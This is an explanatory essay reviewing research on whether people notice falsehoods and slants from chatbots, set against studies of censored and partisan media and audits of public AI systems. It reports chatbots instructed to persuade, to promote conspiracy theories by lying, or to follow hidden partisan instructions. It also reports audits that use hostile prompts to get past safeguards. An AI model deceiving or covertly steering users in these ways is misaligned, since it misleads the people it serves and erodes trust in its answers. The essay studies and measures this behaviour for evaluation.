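A user in a hurry may ask an AI system whether a claim is true instead of searching for evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared this with reading the evidence. They gave 80 online workers 20 claims each to judge, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, so it was hard to guess correctly.

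One group saw only the claims, and a second also saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia. A third saw a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had been given the same passages. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against. A fifth saw the passages and the same explanation as the third group.

People who read ChatGPT's explanation judged 74% of claims correctly on average, compared with 73% for people who read the passages and 59% for people who had no help. Those who read the explanation took about one minute per claim, while those who read the passages took two and a half. These averages obscure how people did on the 22% of claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

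| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation of a claim did worse than people who had nothing to read. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have sensed which ones needed more care.

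At these rates, the explanation leads to more correct judgements than the passages only if the AI system is right on more than about 70% of claims. (At 70%, both methods give about 71% correct judgements.) ChatGPT exceeded that rate overall. But a system that sustains a falsehood is wrong on that subject every time, so the relevant comparison is 35% correct judgements with the explanation against 54% with the passages, however reliable the system is on other subjects.

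The last row of the table is the closest to ordinary cross-checking, in which a user reads the chatbot's answer and also looks at a source. When the explanation was wrong, these participants were right 43% of the time, less often than the group that saw only the passages. The time they took suggests that they did read the passages. The wrong explanation may have influenced how they understood the evidence. If so, a user would do better to look at the source before the chatbot's answer. With only 16 people in each group, the gap may also be partly due to chance.

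Readers who saw only the explanation and rejected a wrong one mostly did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT declared a claim false and then listed facts that supported the claim. Users can't count on a more capable model to contradict itself, and a developer who planted a falsehood would presumably remove such contradictions.

Early evidence about political news was just as discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by humans. The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, while ChatGPT's had no reliable effect.

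That version of ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. If "unsure" counts as a mistake, its accuracy was 52%, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data. These figures are now out of date, and the more useful finding is that people followed bad verdicts. Belief in true headlines fell by almost 13 points when ChatGPT had labelled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them.

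Some participants could choose whether to open each fact-check, which gives a rare measure of how often people check. About half opened nearly all of them, 37 out of 40 on average, while the rest opened seven or eight. In a real audience, a minority of keen checkers may do most of the checking, especially since opening a fact-check in a paid survey takes only one click.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran a newer test with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. They built two chatbots from it, one drawing on left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and the other on right-leaning outlets such as Fox News, and instructed each to reflect the political leaning of its sources. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated the headlines again. In one experiment everyone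 used both chatbots, and in the other each person chose one.

This experiment only partly repeated the older one, since it had no human fact-checkers and compared people with their own earlier ratings. The result was more favourable. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the user's. The chatbot's politics made a difference only for true headlines that were also distant from the user's views. For those headlines, a correct verdict of "true" raised trust less when it came from an opposing chatbot.

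This supports the case for cross-checking, because it suggests that people will accept a correction from an AI system on the other political side, so a user of a slanted chatbot could learn something from a rival with the opposite slant. But He and colleagues also found that people changed their trust when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive. The problem that Si and colleagues and DeVerna and colleagues had measured with GPT-3.5 persisted despite a much better model, live web search and visible links to sources, colour-coded by political leaning. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the average user gains, but someone who meets one of the remaining mistakes may be no better protected.

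### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In the experiments on checking, the AI system's errors were mostly accidental. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) instead tested chatbots that were explicitly told to change people's minds. Nearly 77,000 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

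The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about nine points across the conditions. Instructing the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction, including telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more.

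More persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. The researchers used an AI system, which they tested against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and found 81% of them accurate overall. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated a persuasive effect of 16 points for a chatbot whose model, training and instructions were chosen to persuade as much as possible, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

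The false claims themselves probably did not persuade people. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test of lying because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The inaccuracies more likely arose because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

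Whether falsehoods reduce persuasion matters more for exposure than whether they increase it, because listeners who noticed false claims and held them against the speaker would be harder to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for such a reduction in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and found almost none. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who talked with either an AI system or a human persuader and did not learn which. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than every group of humans.

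Afterwards, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This is the most direct evidence so far on the first stage of exposure, and it indicates that people barely notice falsehoods during a conversation.

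The number of claims also makes checking harder. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 15 minutes. People given Wikipedia passages in the experiment by Si and colleagues needed two and a half minutes per claim, and at that rate checking all 37 would take about an hour and a half. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different kinds of claims, but few users will spend six times as long checking a conversation as having it. Most will check one or two claims, which is too few to reveal a slant.

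Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers allowed the chatbot to lie and instructed it to argue either for or against the theory. It could raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whose chatbot argued for the theory rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose chatbot argued against it.

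Those ratings are a problem for any system that relies on users to report a misleading chatbot. Developers who tuned a chatbot on such ratings would have rewarded the misleading version.

Costello and colleagues found two limits to the damage. Later corrections reversed the effect of the chatbot that had promoted the conspiracy theory, so participants still responded to evidence. And when people wrote mock social media posts, conversations that promoted the theory had little influence on what they wrote, while those that argued against it improved the posts considerably. People may therefore pass on a truth learned from a chatbot more readily than a falsehood, which would help public corrections spread. Both findings concern what happens after someone else has supplied accurate information, so neither shows that users are more likely to notice a falsehood on their own.

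### Noticing a slant and following it anyway

A chatbot's slant can consist largely of what it emphasizes, which leaves a fact-checker little to check. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested whether people notice this kind of slant. They recruited 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and assigned each to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions or none.

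The participants had two tasks. In the first, they gave their opinions on little-known political topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, asked the chatbot about them, and gave their opinions again. Most began by asking for a definition, as they might with a search engine. In the second, they played a mayor who had to divide money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise the budget after hearing the chatbot's advice. Each task required at least three messages, and people sent about five on average.

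The chatbots influenced participants in both tasks. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and gave education 5 points more. Participants' opinions also moved towards the chatbot's side on several topics, including those of people whose party leaned the other way.

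One exception was on topics that liberals usually support, where the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the version without instructions, because that supposedly neutral version also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. A user who compared the two chatbots would have found little difference and might have concluded that neither had a slant.

When the researchers asked directly whether the chatbot was biased, 54% of the people who had used a slanted one said that it was or probably was. That is a high rate after such a short conversation, but the question itself may have prompted some of the suspicion. The figure also counts only correct suspicions, so judging how well people distinguish slanted chatbots from fair ones would also require the share of people who suspected the neutral chatbot.

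People who noticed the slant shifted about as much as people who did not, so noticing it gave no measurable protection. However, Fisher and colleagues had too few participants to detect a modest benefit, and they could not randomly assign people to notice the slant. A strong push in an unwelcome direction, for instance, may both shift people and make them suspicious, which would hide any protection that suspicion gave them.

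Knowledge of AI may have helped a little. Among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support, those who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted significantly less. Two of the budget results were in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. Participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers call the result a hypothesis for further study, so it is weak evidence for recommending AI education as a remedy.

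The transcripts help explain why a suspicious user might still follow the advice. All three versions used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about fairness and vulnerable residents. A user who notices the emphasis may still find those considerations relevant, and would need to think of the ones left out. A chatbot with the opposite slant could supply the missing considerations faster than a fact-check could.

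People who fail to resist a chatbot's slant can still expose it. Reporting the slant helps other users even if the chatbot has already shifted the reporting person's own budget. If even a small fraction of real users became suspicious without a researcher asking, a widely used chatbot would have many users who might report it. They would still have to show that their suspicion was more than a reaction to an unwelcome answer.

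### What a few minutes can show about months of use

All of these experiments are short compared with people's use of chatbots. On average, people in the UK trials spent less than 20 minutes on research, and the conversations about politics lasted about 9 minutes in the 2025 study and 14 in the 2026 one. Some researchers contacted participants again later. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 study, five to ten months after the conversation, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

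These follow-ups measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts. A person who uses the same chatbot every week hears the message again before the effect of the previous conversation has faded. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation a month shifts opinion by 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The total shift just after each conversation would then level off at about 17 points. Weekly conversations would push it higher, unless people tired of the argument or had already moved as far as they were willing to go. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or compound them. Many of their participants returned for several sessions, but generally to discuss other issues, and without any continuing relationship with one chatbot.

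Longer use also gives the user more chances to catch a falsehood. Someone who talks with a chatbot for months will sometimes ask about things they already know, such as their own job, town or family history. They will also read news that contradicts something the chatbot told them, or hear a friend report a different answer. None of this can happen in a nine-minute session with a paid participant who has no reason to look anything up. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often users catch falsehoods, as well as how much chatbots persuade them.

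The effect of months of mostly correct answers on a user's vigilance is harder to guess. In Joel Sobel's model, an adviser can earn trust and then abuse it. To test whether a chatbot could do the same, researchers would have to give people an accurate chatbot for weeks and then introduce a falsehood on one subject. They would have to let people consult any source they liked, and record who noticed, how soon, and whether they told anyone. In the experiments on checking, researchers instead told people to search or showed them the evidence, and in the experiments on persuasion, they gave people a new partner and a single topic.

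## Field studies of censored and partisan media

Censored and partisan news outlets have misled the same audiences for years, while no experiment has yet followed people through months with a misleading chatbot. Researchers have studied what happened in China, East Germany and the United States when some members of such audiences could reach a rival source or were paid to watch one. The results depended heavily on whether people only had *access* to the rival source or made *use* of it by reading or watching it.

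### Free access to an uncensored internet

China blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and *The New York Times*. Cheap software can get around this, but few people buy it. Chen and Yang tested what students would do if they got such software free (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2018; published in the *American Economic Review*, 2019).

Researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities and followed them for 18 months, from late 2015 to April 2017. They set aside 331 students who already had software for bypassing China's internet censorship and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free subscription to a fast and reliable version. Separately, they encouraged a random two-thirds to read foreign news. For two months, these students received newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained that foreign outlets often report sensitive events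 differently. Over the next two months, the students received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that was easy to find on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

Some students received the encouragement without the software, so they could read about the blocked sites but not visit them. This allowed Chen and Yang to separate the effect of access from that of encouragement.

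| | No free access | Free access |
|---|---|---|
| **No encouragement** | Ordinary censorship | 55% activated the software, and almost nobody read foreign news |
| **Encouragement** | Almost no difference from ordinary censorship | 69% activated it, and many kept reading foreign news after the payments ended |

Access alone had almost no effect. In the same lottery, 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account activated it, so students were not simply overlooking the software offer. Active users of the software who received no encouragement spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited a foreign news site, and that share did not rise over the following months.

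Chen and Yang think an important reason for this was that students expected foreign news to add little to what they already read, a belief that keeps people from reading the news that would correct it. Fewer than 1% of the students were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it can't be the explanation. Fear of the government is also an unlikely explanation, because a payment of $2.50 would hardly have overcome it.

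### What changed when students read the news

The newsletters did not get students to read foreign news, but the quizzes did. After the payments stopped, students with both access and encouragement spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on *The New York Times* than students with access alone. That is little time, but its paying US subscribers averaged only about 13 minutes. The students read much more when a major censored story broke, such as the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth. At the end of the experiment, 23% of them paid to renew the software. Some presumably wanted it for Google or entertainment, because many students who had never read foreign news also planned to keep their access.

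By then, the students who had received both access and encouragement correctly answered, on average, 0.9 more of seven questions about censored events, but did no better on events that the Chinese media had covered. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale of 0 to 10. They also trusted Chinese news outlets less, although these remained most students' main source of news. The effect was larger among students who had started out more favourable to the government, which is some evidence against the worry that people simply reject unwelcome information.

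Students who received the encouragement without access hardly changed. Telling people that their usual source leaves things out had no measurable effect on its own, but reading the omitted material changed their beliefs considerably. A general warning that a chatbot may be biased could be just as ineffective.

Some of the new beliefs were less accurate than those of students who had not read foreign news. The encouraged readers predicted that the Shanghai stock index would finish 2017 at 3,046, while the other students predicted about 3,363. The index finished at 3,307. The readers were also further off about economic growth in the United States. They had learned facts that the censors had kept from them, but they also seem to have picked up some of the newspaper's outlook.

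Chen and Yang also measured whether the news spread between roommates. When one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, each roommate became roughly 12 percentage points more likely to know about it. Using these results, they estimated that free access for every student would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only 3 points. Adding the encouragement would raise it by another 30 points, to 98%, and about half of the total increase would come from roommates.

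The researchers suggest that so little news spread because uninformed students did not know what to ask and informed students tended to assume that others already knew. Talking about a censored event may also have seemed riskier than reading about it. Only this last reason depends on censorship. A user who catches a chatbot in a falsehood may also assume that others already know, and friends who have never heard of the subject will not ask about it.

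The participants were students at selective universities, and about a quarter of them left the study before the final survey, at similar rates in every group. The experiment also could not establish whether students kept reading because they had learned the value of foreign news or out of habit.

### Western television in East Germany

East Germans needed no encouragement to use a rival source. By the 1980s most of them could receive West German television, which was in their own language and more popular than East German television. One might expect years of watching it to have turned them against a government that misled them.

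Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found the opposite. They used a once-secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch West German television, Kern and Hainmueller relied on geographic differences in reception rather than a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, where 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts. Dresden was similar to those districts in living conditions and in how it had voted in 1946, before television arrived.

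Kern and Hainmueller compared support for the government in Dresden with support elsewhere, and adjusted for how many people in each place watched. They estimated that watching West German television raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, and raised satisfaction with leisure activities by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They conclude that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under the government more bearable.

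Applications to leave the country fit this explanation. Residents of parts of the Dresden district with no reception applied at more than twice the rate of residents of parts with full or partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, local officials reported that residents had become "much more content" after installing an illegal satellite dish, and that all of them had withdrawn their applications to leave. But the officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

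Reading a rival news source can also improve people's opinions of their own country. *Information from Abroad* reports an experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, in which relatively positive foreign coverage of other countries improved opinions of China among those who had chosen to read it.

West German television had a different effect in 1989, when large numbers of East Germans were leaving for the West, many of them through Hungary. An official East German account in the German Propaganda Archive blamed a "malicious campaign of slander" for luring them away and accused Hungary of breaking its agreements. Viewers of West German news could compare these claims with another report of the same events.

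In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) combined 17,551 ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys with a daily record of what West German news programmes had reported. They compared how ratings responded to those reports in places with and without West German reception. People with access to the reports strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship on state news. Gläßel and Paula conclude that censorship can backfire when people can recognise it using another source.

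The two East German studies are compatible because they measured different things at different times. Kern and Hainmueller measured general support for the government in a relatively calm winter. Their respondents may have disbelieved the state news but still felt attached to the country. Gläßel and Paula measured approval of state media during a crisis, when two sources gave conflicting accounts of an event that mattered to almost everyone. A young viewer could have enjoyed Western serials for years and still been angry when the state news misreported why people were leaving.

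The study of the crisis is more relevant to sustained falsehoods because it examined how people responded to particular distortions. But it also suggests that a falsehood can last a long time alongside a popular rival source if the rival rarely discusses the subject or viewers don't care about it.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Americans can change channels legally and without special software. But a study linking viewing records to voter data found that relatively few viewers whose politics matched a partisan channel also watched a channel on the other side, according to PoliSciData, which summarises political science research.

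David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, the political scientists who conducted that study, also tested what such viewers would learn if they did switch. They published the results in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a right-leaning channel, nearly all of them Republicans. These viewers typically watched Fox for about 14 hours a week (Fortune, 2022). In September 2020, during the pandemic and a presidential campaign, the researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, a rival channel, and used quizzes to check that they were watching.

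The channels differed in the facts they covered as well as the opinions they expressed. Fox played down the severity of the pandemic and consistently implied that Joe Biden, the Democratic candidate, supported defunding the police, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the Channel*. After a month, the paid viewers were 6 percentage points less likely than the others to believe that Biden would end police funding, 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They thought less of President Donald Trump but did not change their party.

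The paid viewers also became more aware of bias at Fox News. This goes further than correcting a few beliefs, since someone who learns that a source leaves out important facts has reason to suspect that it does the same on other subjects. When the payments ended, most of the viewers went back to Fox, and many of the effects seem to have disappeared, although Kalla told the magazine that the later data were inconclusive.

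Broockman and Kalla call their finding *partisan coverage filtering*, which Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* describes as choosing what to report according to whether it helps the outlet's political side. They did not assume that CNN was more objective. Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) describes a CNN appearance in which Kalla said that CNN filtered its coverage too. He said Fox had covered the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-sided reporting than about lies, and a month of CNN would have introduced its own omissions.

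Four quizzes worth $10 in total led the students in Beijing to keep reading for another year, but most of the Fox viewers in the United States returned to their old channel despite being paid as much as $420 over four weeks. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause with confidence. One plausible reason is that the students had discovered a source they knew little about, while the Fox viewers already knew CNN and had chosen not to watch it.

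People can keep a poor opinion of the other side's media because they don't encounter those media. Political Science Now's *Challenging Stereotypes* describes three experiments by Erik Peterson and Ali Kagalwala, who found that people became less hostile to an opposing outlet after seeing coverage from it that contradicted their stereotypes. Reading one good article may therefore make somebody more willing to read another. The Fox viewers' return to their old habits suggests that this willingness does not always last.

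### From television channels to chatbots

Most people with a chatbot can reach a newspaper or a rival chatbot more easily than the Beijing students could reach *The New York Times*, but the experiments in Beijing and the United States give little reason to expect that this access alone will expose a falsehood. The number of competing chatbots is also a poor measure of how often people compare their answers. For example, someone who uses one chatbot for politics and another only for writing code isn't using the second to check the first.

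The Fox experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that people abandon a source once they find it misleading. A chatbot can be harder to give up than a television channel if it also helps with a person's work. A user who decides that it is biased about elections may keep it for everything else, then ask it about the next election because it is already open.

Television viewers usually know more about their source than chatbot users do. East Germans knew that their state controlled its own news, and the Beijing students knew about censorship. Chatbot users may know which company made the product, but they normally don't know which instructions or training text shaped its answers. They therefore have less information for discounting an answer and less reason to start checking.

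Gläßel and Paula could match a week's ratings with that week's news because every viewer received the same broadcast. To repeat their study with a chatbot, researchers would first have to collect the answers it gave users in private.

Television can show people news they did not look for. An East German who turned on a West German channel for a film might see a report about the refugees in Hungary. A chatbot mostly answers questions, and someone who has never heard of an event is unlikely to ask about it. A falsehood that depends on leaving something out may therefore last longer in a chatbot than on television, unless the user also gets news from elsewhere.

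Chatbots have one clear advantage, since a user can ask for the other side's case in a single sentence. The Fox viewers had to spend hours watching a channel they disliked to learn what Fox had left out.

However, the same system writes both answers, so the second is not an independent source. A chatbot that has learned a false account of an event may base the opposing case on it, and one whose developer has instructed it to hide a scandal may leave the scandal out of both answers. The request is still useful if the second answer names an event, document or critic that the first did not mention, because the user can then look that up elsewhere.

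## Audits of public chatbots

Researchers outside the AI companies cannot see what chatbots tell people in private, so they run *audits*, in which they put a fixed set of questions to public AI systems and grade the answers. Because auditors check only for falsehoods they already know about, an audit can show whether a known falsehood persists, but not whether anyone would notice a new one.

### How an audit works

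Auditors begin by choosing false claims. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, uses its own catalogue of provably false claims about politics, health, international affairs and companies, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*. NewsGuard has a stake in the results, because its ratings are worth more if chatbots choose their sources badly. Auditors must know that each claim is false, which rules out most arguments about causes and motives, where a slant is likely to last longest.

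The auditors then write three kinds of question. A neutral question asks whether something happened, a leading question assumes that it did and asks why, and a hostile question tries to get around the system's safeguards, as a propagandist might. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends using all three, because some real users want their assumptions confirmed and others want to produce propaganda. That is reasonable, but an average over the three doesn't show how often the chatbot fails for each kind of user. Suppose a chatbot failed on 10% of neutral questions, 25% of leading ones and 70% of hostile ones. Its average failure rate would be 35%, although it would mislead people who asked neutral questions only 10% of the time.

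Some tests use only unusual requests. In 2026 the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots, in French and from Paris, for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude provided summaries, quotations and links, while Meta AI consistently refused. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* points out that this reveals a vulnerability but does not show how often it occurs in ordinary conversations.

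Asking each question only once may also mislead the auditor. In October 2023, four people asked three chatbots the same 28 questions about Russia's war in Ukraine for *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), producing 336 answers. They worked on the same university network at about the same time and started a new conversation for each question. Even so, two of them got answers of differing accuracy from Bing Chat (now Microsoft's Copilot) on 53% of the questions. The two most similar runs of Perplexity differed on only 3%. In one run, Google's Bard (now Gemini) rejected the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, but in another it treated the claim as a realistic possibility.

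These systems are three years old, and the researchers counted a change from "true" to "partially true" as a difference. The differences most likely came from the randomness that developers build into language models to make their answers less predictable. Because of this randomness, other people may not be able to reproduce a false answer that a user reports. But it also lets users check an answer easily by repeating the question. If half of a chatbot's answers to a question are false, someone who asks it in four fresh conversations has a 7 in 8 chance of getting both a true answer and a false one.

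Finally, graders compare each answer with a reference answer. The two graders in the Ukraine audit agreed well on accuracy (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some reference answers were uncertain. For Russian military deaths, the researchers accepted any figure from 120,000 to 240,000, and the chatbots gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000.

A chatbot's failure rate on falsehoods chosen for an audit is higher than the rate at which it repeats hoaxes in ordinary use, because most questions have nothing to do with a hoax in circulation. If 1 question in 200 did, a chatbot that failed on 35% of those would repeat a hoax in fewer than 2 answers per 1,000. The audit would not measure its other mistakes. For a sustained falsehood, the audit's failure rate is still the relevant one, because the people at risk are those who ask about that subject.

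### NewsGuard's audit of August 2025

Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Claude had the lowest rate, at 10%, and Inflection's Pi the highest, at 57%, The Decoder reported. ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot were both at 40%.

NewsGuard's explanation is that the chatbots had gained live web search and stopped declining to answer. They now answered every question, sometimes from unreliable pages. The figures for July 2025, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), put the increase in context. (The debunking shares for the two Augusts are what remains after subtracting the other rows.)

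| Result | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

The headline doubling of the false rate exaggerates the chatbots' decline. First, they debunked more claims in August 2025 than a year earlier, because many of the old refusals had turned into correct answers. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. Second, the rate in July 2025 was only two points above the rate in August 2024. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, so the set changes each month, and some sets are presumably harder than others. Comparing two Augusts therefore can't show how much of the rise came from harder claims and how much from worse chatbots.

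Still, the loss of refusals matters for exposure, because a refusal at least tells the user to look elsewhere.

The rates for individual chatbots are rough. They are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot answered 30 questions. If so, Claude gave three false answers and Gemini gave five, a difference too small to rank them. Pi gave 17, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

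Perplexity's result is the most important for anyone who relies on a chatbot's past record. The chatbot debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% of the claims a year later. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard did not explain the decline but noted user complaints on a Reddit forum. Harder claims are unlikely to be the whole reason, because Mistral's rate stayed at 37% over the same year and Claude's was also unchanged. A user who tested Perplexity thoroughly in 2024 and found no errors would have had good evidence about the system at that time, but not about the one in use a year later.

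### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries in 2026

Chatbots did better in a newer test, which also examined the alternative of using a search engine. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR collected results from four search engines, along with the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show above their links.

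NPR checked whether each AI answer began with a correct verdict or a direct challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that passed all three tests as debunks, those that failed all three as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. It counted muddled answers as failures too.

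On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. All six challenged the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. When asked about an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts.

The comparison with search engines used a more lenient standard. NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative at all. A search failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The chatbots' advantage is more convincing because the standard arguably favoured search engines. A search could pass with a single accurate link, which a real user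 might not click on.

Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing did so for fewer than half, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

These results do not prove that chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's 2025 audit, because NPR used no hostile prompts, tested fewer chatbots and looked only at state propaganda. The questions were also in English, and chatbots may do worse in other languages.

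A muddled answer can be nearly as misleading as a failure. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph of its answer did Meta AI say that no official confirmation had been found. A reader who stopped before then would have seen the story attributed to a respectable magazine without that caveat.

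Google's spokesperson objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. They are right about normal use, for the reason already given, but someone who has just come across propaganda may well ask such a question. The objection about context is harder to dismiss because its strength depends on how much of an answer people read.

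Companies also responded by changing the answers. Google said it had already updated some of them, and the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produced an AI summary. A news organisation's audit can therefore get a falsehood fixed quickly. But a company can correct its answers to the tested questions without fixing the underlying fault, and nobody can then repeat the original test. To find out whether the fault remains, auditors would have to ask new questions about the same narratives and about others they had not shown the company.

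### Questions about the news in general

Public broadcasters have examined news answers more broadly, without starting from hoaxes. The latest edition of their study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, which led the research. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

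Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. This often-quoted figure counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is not a rate of falsehood. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content* notes that the overall figure rises to 81% when minor problems are included.

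A user could catch many of the errors with a single search. Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary election because it ignored the vote of May 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. Perplexity claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing on the accusation that Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, although RTP had covered it. The second error is harder to catch by cross-checking, since it could persuade a user that there was no article to look for.

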